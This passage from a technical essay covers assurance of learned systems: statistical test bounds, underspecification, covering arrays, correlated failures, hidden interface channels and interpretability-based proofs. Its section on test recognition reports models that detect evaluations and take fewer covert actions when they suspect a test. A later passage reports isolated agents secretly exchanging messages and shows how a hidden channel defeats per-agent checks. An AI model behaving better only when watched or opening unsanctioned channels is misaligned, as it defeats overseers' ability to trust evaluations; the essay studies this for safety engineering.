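A set of robustness proofs can support a statistical claim, so Khlaaf and Ryan go a little too far when they conclude that it is unclear what assurance, if any, this kind of analysis provides. In Kaulen's experiment, the verifier proved robustness for 66.04 per cent of 10,000 test pictures. If those pictures are a random sample, the share for all pictures from the same source is within about one percentage point of that figure, with 95 per cent confidence. The claim therefore depends on how the pictures were chosen, as in ordinary testing.

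### What failure-free trials prove

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is approximately *e*^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that

*p* < 3/*n*.

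If a network recognises the pedestrian in each of 3,000 randomly chosen pictures, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in a thousand. The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of possible pictures, so sampling still works where proofs are infeasible.

However, the trials have to be independent. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 3,000 in five minutes, but consecutive pictures are nearly identical, so they provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate encounters. The count also restarts after retraining.

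The bound also applies only to the conditions from which the sample came. If fog appears in one picture in a thousand and the network misses every pedestrian in fog, the overall failure rate is one in a thousand, and a sample of 3,000 pictures has about a 5 per cent chance of containing no fog. If the car then moves to a coast where one picture in ten is foggy, the same network's failure rate rises to one in ten.

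Small failure rates take far too long to confirm in this way. As the aircraft example showed, confirming a rate of one failure per billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 34 years with 10,000 copies of a system running day and night. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, described this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

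A common proposal is to run several independently written programs and compare their answers. If each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred affects both programs, they fail together once in ten million hours, which is a thousand times as often. Engineers would have to observe the system for about that long to measure the rate of joint failures, so the proposal doesn't remove the need for impractically long testing.

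An experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986 also gives evidence against assuming that failures are independent. They ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases, and the versions failed on the same cases significantly more often than independence would predict. Networks trained on the same pictures may well share weaknesses too.

Butler and Finelli wrote about ordinary software, for which engineers have other evidence, such as readable code, structural coverage and sometimes proofs. DO-178C relies on this kind of evidence and does not require a measured failure rate. Learned components lack much of this evidence, so the case for their safety depends more on statistics, which can support only modest claims. This is a good reason to start with less critical functions, as both aviation regulators are doing.

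### A proposal for statistical guarantees

Bensalem and colleagues accept that a statistical guarantee is the realistic goal, because uncertainty about the environment makes an absolute one infeasible in practice. Let *f*(*x*) be the correct answer for an input *x*, *N*(*x*) the network's answer, and *O*(*x*) the probability that *x* occurs in use. The network's error is

err(*N*) = the sum of *O*(*x*) over all *x* for which *N*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*).

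The guarantee they want is

P(err(*N*) ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

for small ε and δ. The bound from *n* failure-free trials has this form, with ε at about 3/*n* and δ at 5 per cent.

One proposed approach is to analyse the whole system first and then the learned component. Since a network is unlikely to be free of failures by itself, the approach combines it with a monitor. The monitor groups recorded inputs by the values they produce inside the network and encloses each group of values in a box, which represents either correct or incorrect behaviour. It accepts the network's answer to a new input if the values that input produces fall into a "correct" box and rejects the answer if they fall into an "incorrect" one.

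The guarantee then has two parts, a bound on the error rate within each box and a bound on how often new inputs fall outside all the boxes. For example, 300 independent inputs in one box with no errors would support an error rate below 1 per cent in that box. Those inputs have to be new, because testing on the ones that determined the box's shape would underestimate the error rate. With 100 boxes and 95 per cent confidence in each bound, up to five might be wrong on average, so an overall guarantee needs higher confidence in each bound.

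Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two parts for future work. The proposal also depends on *O*, which is hard to know before a car has driven. In a closed loop, *O* itself depends on the network, because a car that brakes later takes different pictures. A sample collected with one controller may therefore not represent what the next one will encounter.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

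Networks with similar test scores can have learned different things. If nearly all the pedestrians in a data set are on zebra crossings, one network may learn to recognise people and another to recognise crossings. Their scores could be almost equal, but only the second would miss someone who steps out between parked cars. An engineer who knew this would test the networks on pedestrians away from crossings, but neither the scores nor the weights show that those are the critical points.

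D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained sets of networks with the same data and design, changing only details such as the random numbers used at the start of training. The networks in each set scored almost the same on ordinary test data. Their scores varied much more on stress tests, such as pixelated photographs or medical images from an unfamiliar type of camera.

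Language models can differ even more. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of a model to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

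Standard scores are still informative in many cases. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many models and found that those with higher scores on ordinary test data usually did better on data from other sources too. But *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney et al., 2023) found real data sets where models that did better on data like the training data (ID) tended to do worse on data from elsewhere (OOD). The developers of a new system don't know in advance which pattern applies to it.

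### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the system detects that it is being tested. For years, software in Volkswagen diesel cars detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and reduced emissions only then. Researchers later found the responsible code in the engine software, which was possible because a change of behaviour in ordinary software comes from a specific part of the program.

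A language model has no such readable branch, but its inputs can contain many clues about whether it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 conversations and tasks from 61 data sets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. That model is more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

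Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user. In tests of o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, and they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

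For the statistical bound, this is another case of sampling from the wrong distribution. The weights are the same in the test and in use, so any difference in behaviour must come from the inputs or from chance. If the model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, a million successful trials with such signs provide little evidence about inputs without them.

Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by replaying recorded requests from real users. This works when the model only has to write a single reply to a recorded conversation. It is much harder when the model is an agent that takes actions, because the evaluator has to simulate the files, websites and people that respond to each action, and any unrealistic detail can reveal the test. Realistic tests are hardest to build for the most dangerous actions, because evaluators don't want to try those on real systems.

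## How couplings escape point-by-point checks

Engineers who check critical points often start from a normal case and change one thing at a time. The braking car can pass every such check and still fail when low sun, a wet road and a pedestrian half hidden by a van occur together. Whether the separate checks give any warning depends on how the conditions' effects combine.

### Sums and interactions

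A function *f* of *n* inputs is additive if

*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *c* + *g*₁(*x*₁) + … + *g*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

where *c* is a constant and each *g* depends on one input only. A tester can learn everything about such a function by varying the inputs singly. With ten yes-or-no inputs, 11 measurements (one with every input off and one with each input on alone) determine all 1,024 outputs, because the changes simply add up.

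Two inputs *a* and *b* are coupled if their effects do not add up in this way. Four measurements are enough to detect it:

*f*(1, 1) − *f*(1, 0) − *f*(0, 1) + *f*(0, 0)

This is zero for every additive function. A single ReLU unit can make it non-zero. Take

ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1.5).

The unit returns 0 when both inputs are 0. It still returns 0 when only one input is 1, because the sum in brackets is then −0.5. When both inputs are 1, it returns 0.5. A tester who changes one input at a time would conclude that neither input matters.

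Pass-or-fail checks can miss a dangerous combination even when the effects are additive. Suppose the car normally stops 16 metres from a pedestrian, and low sun, a wet road and a half-hidden pedestrian each reduce that distance by 4 metres. Any one of them leaves 12 metres and any two leave 8, so the car still meets its 5-metre minimum. All three together leave 4 metres, which is below it. An engineer could predict this from four drives, one normal and one with each hazard alone, but only by recording the distances instead of just "pass". If the effects are coupled, as in the ReLU unit, even those distances aren't enough to predict the combined result.

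The smallest number of conditions that must hold together to trigger a failure is its interaction order. Here it is three.

### Ten conditions and one failure

Suppose a simulator can switch ten road conditions on or off, and the car fails whenever low sun, a wet road and a half-hidden pedestrian occur together. The other seven conditions have 2⁷ = 128 possible settings, so the car fails in 128 of the 1,024 combinations, or one in eight.

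An engineer who doesn't know this might test the normal case, each condition alone and every pair of conditions. That makes 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 checks. The car passes them all because none of them turns on three conditions at once.

Now suppose the engineer tosses a coin for each condition instead. Each random check has a one-in-eight chance of including the dangerous three, so the probability that 56 checks all miss them is

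(7/8)⁵⁶ ≈ 0.0006.

The random checks do better because a typical one switches on about five conditions, while the hand-picked checks all stay close to the normal case.

A covering array does better still. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as a table of tests that includes every combination of values for any *t* factors, where *t* is the array's strength. For ten yes-or-no conditions, 12 tests are enough for strength three. One such array has as its rows the digits 11011100010, their ten rotations and a row of 11 zeros, with one column deleted. Any three of its columns contain all eight patterns from 000 to 111, so at least one test switches on the dangerous three, and the engineer doesn't need to know which three they are. Twelve random tests would miss them about 20 per cent of the time.

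Covering arrays have a weakness called masking. If one of the ten conditions is thick fog, and the car won't drive in fog, six of the 12 tests reveal nothing about the other nine conditions. The engineer has to notice this and rerun those combinations without fog.

Random checks also stop catching failures as the interaction order rises. The next table uses the same ten conditions and 56 random checks, and varies only the number of conditions required to trigger the failure.

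| Interaction order | Failing combinations out of 1,024 | Chance that 56 random checks miss them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 128 | 0.06% |
| 4 | 64 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 32 | 17% |
| 6 | 16 | 41% |
| 8 | 4 | 80% |
| 10 | 1 | 95% |

An engineer can test all 1,024 combinations of ten binary conditions. With 30 conditions and a failure of order 20, about one combination in a million fails. A 95 per cent chance of finding one requires about three million random checks, and a covering array of strength 20 needs at least 2²⁰ tests, or just over a million.

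Setting each condition by coin toss also makes rare conditions appear half the time. In ordinary driving, low sun, a wet road and a half-hidden pedestrian might each occur in one encounter out of 100. If they were independent, all three would coincide once in a million encounters. Recorded trips would then miss a failure that needs all three about as often as coin-toss tests miss one that needs 20 conditions.

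### How many conditions trigger ordinary software failures

Testers could run far fewer tests if they knew the highest interaction order in advance. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values, which makes 10²⁰ combinations. If no failure needs more than four particular values, a covering array of strength four finds every failure with roughly 20,000 tests.

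The researchers collected the data they could find on real failures. Of 342 reports from 15 years of medical device recalls in the United States, 109 gave enough detail to count the conditions that triggered the failure. Testing all pairs of settings would have revealed 97 per cent of those flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues added 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and again found no failure that needed many conditions.

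Some famous disasters had very few triggering conditions. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity exceeded that of Ariane 4. Kuhn and colleagues count this as one condition.

Later work did not raise the maximum, which NIST's *Our Research Program* puts at six variables across thousands of failure reports. But NIST's early data page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the evidence then available "certainly not conclusive", and Kuhn and colleagues stress that nobody can know in advance how many interacting variables a given system's faults will involve.

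Bug reports are also a biased sample. A failure that needs ten conditions occurs rarely, and when it does, people may not be able to reproduce or diagnose it. The count excludes two thirds of the medical recalls because their reports lacked detail. Programs small enough to test exhaustively provide better evidence. According to NIST, several studies found that covering all combinations of four to six factors detected every fault that exhaustive testing did.

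Kuhn and colleagues name two further limits, and both apply to the braking car. First, covering arrays need a short list of values for each input, so testers must divide a continuous quantity such as distance into ranges and assume that the program treats all values in a range alike. Second, the method may work less well if failures depend on sequences of events, as they do in a closed loop.

### No known bound for trained networks

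The NIST figures come from ordinary software, and no comparable bound seems to exist for trained networks. Interaction orders in ordinary software are probably low partly because programmers rarely write a branch that tests more than a few conditions at once. A unit in a network, by contrast, may add up thousands of values.

The design of a network certainly doesn't provide a bound. The unit

ReLU(*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ − *n* + 0.5)

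returns 0 unless all *n* inputs are 1, and then returns 0.5. With *n* = 2 it is the unit described above, and with *n* = 1,000 it needs a thousand conditions. Training on ordinary examples may seldom produce such a unit, since hardly any example would switch it on. Somebody who wanted to hide a backdoor could write one in by hand. So the typical order in trained networks is an empirical question, and for now an engineer who stops at combinations of six is borrowing a figure from a different kind of program.

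The order also depends on how people describe the input. The braking car's failure has order three when described by scene conditions, but it may depend on thousands of pixels, because no single pixel value reveals a half-hidden pedestrian. A covering array over scene conditions is therefore much more useful than one over pixels, but it combines only the conditions that somebody has listed. If the network is also sensitive to the van's colour, and colour isn't on the list, every test may happen to use a white van.

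Even without a bound, engineers can count which combinations their data include. NIST researchers call this combinatorial coverage and see uses for it in machine learning. A data set might contain thousands of pictures with low sun and thousands with wet roads but only a handful with both. By counting, engineers can find that gap before they train or test a network.

### Which way separate checks err

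Couplings also matter when a requirement limits several outputs of a network together. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) studied a network that finds 23 landmarks, such as points on the wings, in a picture of a parked aircraft. A second program calculates the camera's position from these landmarks. Errors in different landmarks can cancel or reinforce each other in that calculation, so the real requirement is a joint limit on all 23 errors.

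An earlier method by Luo and others gave each landmark its own limit and checked the landmarks separately. The new method searches for any combination of errors that breaks the joint limit. In both cases, the task was to prove that the calculated position stays within tolerance when a person or vehicle appears next to the aircraft.

| Permitted error in the camera's position and angle | Proved by separate checks | Proved by the joint check | Passed 100 random samples |
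|---|---|---|---|
| full tolerance | 47.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| half | 0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| a fifth | 0% | 71.6% | 100% |
| a tenth | 0% | 10.3% | 88.7% |

In this study, the separate checks never approved a network that violated the joint limit, but they rejected many cases that satisfied it. At full tolerance, the joint check took an average of 12 seconds per picture, compared with 8 for the separate checks, and the difference grew when objects covered part of the aircraft. The joint check's success rate was low at the tightest tolerance. Luo and Liu attribute the gap between proofs and samples to loose bounds on what the network can output.

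Separate checks can also err on the unsafe side. In a small example from the same study, two landmarks each have a vertical and a horizontal error in pixels, and the four errors must sum to between −1 and 1. The earlier method lets the first landmark move one pixel sideways and the second not at all. Any combination within these limits also meets the joint limit, so a proof based on them is valid, but they forbid harmless cases in which the two errors cancel.

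Suppose a tester instead checks each landmark while keeping the other in its correct position. If the first landmark moves one pixel down, the sum is 1 and the check passes. If the second moves one pixel to the right, the sum is also 1 and the check passes. If both move at once, the sum is 2, which violates the requirement.

Whether a separate check is too strict or too lenient therefore depends on what it assumes about the other parts. If its limits allow for the worst the other parts may do, as interval bounds for a neural network do, the result is safe but may be too strict. If it holds the other parts at their normal values, as most tests do, it can approve a system that fails.

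### Entanglement between components

Engineers usually limit the effects of a change by dividing a system into components with clear boundaries. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that learned components weaken those boundaries. Training mixes all the input signals together, so a change in the distribution of one signal may change the best weights for all the others. They called this entanglement and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The principle also applies to training settings and the choice of data.

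Improving a component can therefore make the whole system worse. Suppose the braking car has a network that estimates distance and always reads 3 metres short. The engineers who tuned the controller found that braking had to begin at a reading of 28 metres, when the true distance was 31. Another team later retrains the network and removes the error. The network now scores better on its own test set, and the unchanged controller still passes all its tests. But the car now starts braking at a true distance of 28 metres and stops 3 metres from the pedestrian.

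This kind of coupling is easy to find if somebody tests the whole car after every change, or if the controller's proof states its assumption about the readings and somebody checks the new network against that assumption. Sculley and colleagues described a harder case, in which other teams use a model's output without telling its maintainers, who then have no list of what to retest.

### Failures with a shared cause

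Two components that exchange no signals can still fail together if something in their past made both wrong in the same way. Knight and Leveson showed this in 1986 with 27 separately written programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI agents instead of programmers. They kept the original specification, for a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and ran 48 agent-written programs on a million random inputs.

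At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using a different agent or programming language did not remove the excess. Most of the failing programs contained the same geometry error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

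Combining programs still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three and took a majority vote, and the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of voting, because one program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of the total for all 48. Without it, the average for single programs would be about 173. Voting works very well when only one program is wrong, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three share. Almost a third of the groups still failed on some inputs.

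*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30 per cent. Mixing models therefore helps, but an engineer who multiplies the failure rates together will be far too optimistic.

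Language models also often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. More accurate models made the same errors more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

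Those models are old, but the pattern also appears in the benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Models that got a question wrong there picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, but the vote had no way to identify which one.

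Some of this agreement may come from the questions rather than the models. People also choose tempting wrong options, and if the answer key contains a mistake, good models will agree on an answer that the key marks as wrong. Voting still fails to catch a shared mistake, whether it comes from common training data, an ambiguous specification or a misleading picture.

The same problem affects a language model that checks another model's work. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. In the braking car, a radar is less likely than a second camera network to fail in the same situations as the first, though heavy rain can affect both radar and camera.

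### Channels missing from the interface

Assume-guarantee reasoning handles couplings between components well as long as the interface lists them. The interface is the set of signals through which the components can affect each other in the model. In the rule's conclusion that *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ has the property *P*, the symbol ∥ joins the two components only through those signals.

In the braking car's proof, the network's only signal to the controller is the report of an obstacle, which arrives by the time the car is 31 metres away. If both programs run on the same processor, a crowded street could delay the controller by 0.2 seconds, because the network has more candidate objects to examine and uses more processor time. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 4 metres in that time, so it begins to brake 27 metres from the pedestrian and stops 2 metres away. Tests of the controller on a separate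 computer would not reveal this delay.

The theorem remains true of the model, in which the network cannot slow the controller down. To repair the proof, an engineer has to add processor time to the interface and prove a limit on how much of it the network uses. This is routine once somebody has noticed the channel, but applying the rule does not reveal that a channel is missing, because every step of the proof is valid without it. Timing is a known channel of this kind that the seL4 proof leaves out. Sifakis warns of the same problem on a larger scale, where flaws in a large network of systems can undermine a rigorously designed critical system connected to it.

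Isolation between AI agents is one such assumption. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

A small calculation shows how completely a missing channel can defeat checks of single agents. Let *s* be a secret string of zeros and ones, and let *r* be a random string of the same length. One agent holds *r*. The other holds *s* ⊕ *r*, where ⊕ compares the strings digit by digit and writes 1 wherever they differ. Each agent's string is pure noise by itself, so no examination of either agent, however thorough, could extract the secret from it. If the first agent sends *r* to the second, the second calculates

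(*s* ⊕ *r*) ⊕ *r* = *s*

and has the whole secret. Any proof that neither agent can learn *s* depends entirely on the claim that no message can pass between them. An evaluator therefore has to test that claim on the system where the agents actually run, including shared storage and other services that nobody intended for messages.

### Accidents in which no component fails

Safety engineers faced these problems long before machine learning. Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with Knight, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that many accidents happen even though every component works as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the software most likely mistook a brief false signal from the unfolding landing legs for touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still well above the ground. Such signals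 were normal for the legs, and the software met its written requirements.

Leveson concludes that reliable components do not make a system safe, and she proposes treating safety as a control problem. Analysts identify which commands would be dangerous in which circumstances, such as shutting down an engine before landing, and then look for every way the system could issue them.

One objection is that "no component failed" depends on what counts as a failure. The lander's software requirements omitted the false signal, and an engineer could call that omission a fault in the software. Leveson's point still holds, because the software would have passed a test against its requirements whether or not the omission is called a fault. A more practical objection is that her method still relies on people to think of the dangerous circumstances. It gives them a more systematic way to look but doesn't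 guarantee that the list is complete.

The sociologist Charles Perrow went further in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He called a system complex if its parts can interact in ways that the operators neither expect nor see, and tightly coupled if one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. (Perrow's "coupling" thus refers to speed and lack of slack, and his "complexity" is closer to what this section means by coupling.) He argued that in systems with both features, serious accidents are bound to happen eventually, and extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding interactions.

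His main case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, and a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Each fault was minor, and the damage came from their combination, which led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling.

Perrow's critics doubt that such accidents are inevitable. Andrew Hopkins, in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001), traced the accident to poor management. A similar valve had stuck open at another American plant in 1977, so on this view the combination was already known, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Other researchers pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and fast but have few serious accidents. Perrow also offered no way to measure complexity or coupling, which makes his prediction hard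 to test.

The critics are probably right that "inevitable" is too strong, but Perrow's two features still suggest that engineers can remove interactions instead of trying to test them all. In the example with ten road conditions, the car could pull over whenever more than two of them hold. The 56 checks would then cover every combination in which the car is allowed to drive. The car would fail to complete some journeys, and the approach works only if it can reliably detect all ten conditions, including a pedestrian half hidden by a van.

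## What knowing part of the model's reasoning adds

A tester who reads the rule "brake if the distance is below 31 metres" knows to test on both sides of 31. Nobody can read such a rule directly off a trained network, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover one by working out which algorithm the weights implement. If they succeed, engineers could derive the points where its behaviour changes and prove more about the network with less search.

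Knowing where the units in Bollig's maximum network switch on or off makes 12 tests enough to prove that the network always returns the larger of its two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Its three units switch only on the lines *x*₁ = *x*₂ and *x*₂ = 0. These lines divide the inputs into four regions, and within each region both the network's output and the true maximum are linear. Two linear functions of two inputs are identical if they agree at three points not on one line, so three such tests in each region are enough. Without knowledge of the lines, the same 12 tests would not prove that the network is correct on any other inputs.

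### Proofs about a small transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each transformer receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. It has one layer with one attention head, which combines information from the four numbers by taking a weighted average. The 151 copies, trained from different random starting points, were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs on average. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all.

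The researchers worked out from the weights that the copies all use the same method. The head gives more weight to larger numbers, then copies the one with the most weight. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, which suggests testing inputs whose largest number is only slightly above the others. If the input is 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets only 53 per cent of the weight, but it gets 99 per cent if the other three numbers are 45. Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in one input out of 7,000.

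Each proof consists of a general argument and a calculation. The argument shows that the calculation gives a valid lower limit on accuracy for any weights, and the researchers ran the calculation on the weights of a particular copy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The table shows four of their 102 strategies, with averages over the 151 copies.

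| What the proof does | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Runs only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also treats all sufficiently small numbers as one worst case | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also replaces parts of the network with simpler approximations | 61.0% | 2 million |

The second strategy relies on the weighted average. For the input 12, 40, 7, 25, it checks simpler inputs such as 12, 40, 12, 25 and 7, 40, 7, 25, which keep the largest number and the last one. The last number matters because the network gives its answer at that position. If the network is right on all the simpler inputs, it is also right on the original. That leaves about 87,000 combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other number to check. The guarantee drops below 99.92 per cent because the proof counts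 an input as wrong if the network gets any of its simpler versions wrong.

The third strategy uses the discovery that weight rises with size and barely depends on the last number. Its proof is one-sixteenth as long as the second's, but it guarantees only 70 per cent accuracy, which is weak for a network that is almost always right. More understanding made the proofs shorter, and among proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues found better guarantees for the copies of the network that matched the explanation more closely.

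### Errors that compound

An explanation's residue is whatever it leaves out. In these transformers the residue is tiny, because one simple pattern accounts for nearly all of the attention head's weighting and is about 620 times as strong as the next. But the weighting comes from multiplying several matrices, and when the researchers simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee useless.

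*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how such errors grow in a deeper network. If layer *l* can magnify an earlier error by a factor *K* and adds a new error of at most ε, the limit on the total error is

*e*ₗ = *K*·*e*ₗ₋₁ + ε.

With *K* = 2 and ε = 0.01, the limit on the error is 0.01 after one layer and about 41 after twelve. The real errors may largely cancel and stay at a few hundredths, but a proof can use this only if we know why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation. They suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case, which would give up the guarantee.

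### Later work, up to the size of GPT-2

Researchers have since moved from toy networks to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. Most of their proofs cover a single layer, individual attention heads or a specially rebuilt model.

"Interactions between crosscoder features" uses a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the model's internal values as a sum of features, ideally ones with a meaning people can recognise. The proof calculates each feature's effect separately and adds up the results, so its error term measures how strongly the features interact. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature at each neuron accounts for 30 per cent of the total on average. Training with a penalty on interactions raised this to 80 per cent, but made the error in describing the model 20 per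 cent larger. The limits the proof gives are informative for a single layer of neurons but still worthless for the whole model.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a network verifier to calculate, for each layer, a proven upper limit on how far such descriptions can differ from GPT-2 over a whole neighbourhood of inputs. The gap was substantial and grew in later layers. Retraining one description with verification in mind cut the limit by about 90 per cent, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably survived a change of wording. Part of the reason is that GPT-2 is itself sensitive to wording. Replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21 per cent of cases. The proofs for separate layers can't yet be combined into a proof about the whole model, because the values covered at each layer don't include everything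 the previous layer can produce.

Proofs can also correct an existing explanation. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in GPT-2 as detectors of repeated names. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 60 sentences, letting every number that encodes the words vary by up to 0.0005. One head provably kept its main target in all 60 sentences, but this could be proved for the other head in only one. With a variation of 0.002, no proof succeeded for either head. Even this larger variation is at most 7 per cent of the change needed to swap a word fragment for its nearest neighbour, so the proofs do not cover replacing a single word.

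*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) got further by changing the model. Somani replaced selected attention heads in a GPT-2-sized network with short readable programs and adjusted only the connections around them. He then proved that a path with three connections chooses correctly between a single and a double closing quotation mark for 1,280 prompts, and that small changes to the path's final values don't alter the choice. The check took 67 seconds. For the very similar task of choosing between square and curly brackets, an exact explanation needed all 144 attention heads. Installing a readable program also didn't guarantee that the network would use it. In a much smaller model, retraining restored the right answers by bypassing the program.

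### The argument from partial knowledge

Explanations of large models will probably stay incomplete for some time. The following argument sets out what that means for engineers who use them to choose critical points:

1. The explanation accounts for part of the model's behaviour.
2. Points chosen from the explanation test that part.
3. A coupling in the unexplained part has no influence on which points the engineers choose.
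4. So the coupling stays untested.

The premises are sound, but the conclusion is slightly too strong. A test runs the whole model, including the part nobody understands, so it can trigger an unexplained coupling by chance. How often this happens depends on what the engineers do with the conditions the explanation leaves out.

In the example with ten road conditions, the car fails when low sun, a wet road and a half-hidden pedestrian coincide. If an explanation shows that the network's answer depends on these three conditions, the engineers need only eight tests to try every combination of them, and one of the eight finds the failure that 56 hand-picked checks missed. Suppose the car also fails when three of the other seven conditions coincide. The eight tests cannot find this second failure if the engineers keep those seven switched off. If they instead toss a coin to set each of the seven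 in every test, the chance of missing it is (7/8)⁸, or 34 per cent, and more tests reduce it further. An explanation is therefore a good reason to add tests of the conditions it identifies, but the engineers should still vary the others.

### Bounding the residue or sampling it

The argument from partial knowledge loses its force if somebody can limit the effect of the unexplained part. Suppose the braking network reports an obstacle when a score *s*(*x*) is positive, and split the score into an explained part *g* and a residue *r*:

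*s*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) + *r*(*x*).

If a verifier proves that the residue *r*(*x*) lies between −ρ and ρ for every *x* in a region, then *g*(*x*) alone determines the answer wherever in that region it is above ρ or below −ρ. Engineers only have to examine the region's other inputs. The residue may still contain couplings, but within the region they can change the answer only for those inputs.

This kind of limit can cover couplings that no realistic test would trigger, such as the ReLU unit that stays at zero unless a thousand yes-or-no inputs are all on. Interval arithmetic shows at once that the unit's output cannot exceed 0.5. If this unit is the whole residue and *g* is above 0.5, the network will report the obstacle whatever the unit outputs.

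Useful limits are available for one layer, or for a small neighbourhood of one input, but they loosen quickly with depth. Zhang and colleagues prove limits for the first layer of GPT-2. For deeper layers, they estimate the residue from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of up to 2. In a small four-layer test model, the proven limit was at least 75 times the sampled estimate. They found no counterexample in 450 trials and describe all their results as sound. But samples tend to miss rare couplings, and even doubling the estimate would not cover a missed value 50 times as large.

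Experiments on small image networks show that samples can mislead. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) looked for circuits, which are small parts of a network that produce nearly the same output as the whole. The usual method removes components one at a time as long as the output stays close on sampled inputs. Only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of the circuits found this way, depending on the data set, stayed close on every input in a small neighbourhood. When a verifier checked each removal, all the resulting circuits stayed close, and they were only slightly larger. The verified search took about 50 minutes per circuit for CIFAR-10 images, compared with a quarter of a second for sampling.

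### When partial understanding is enough

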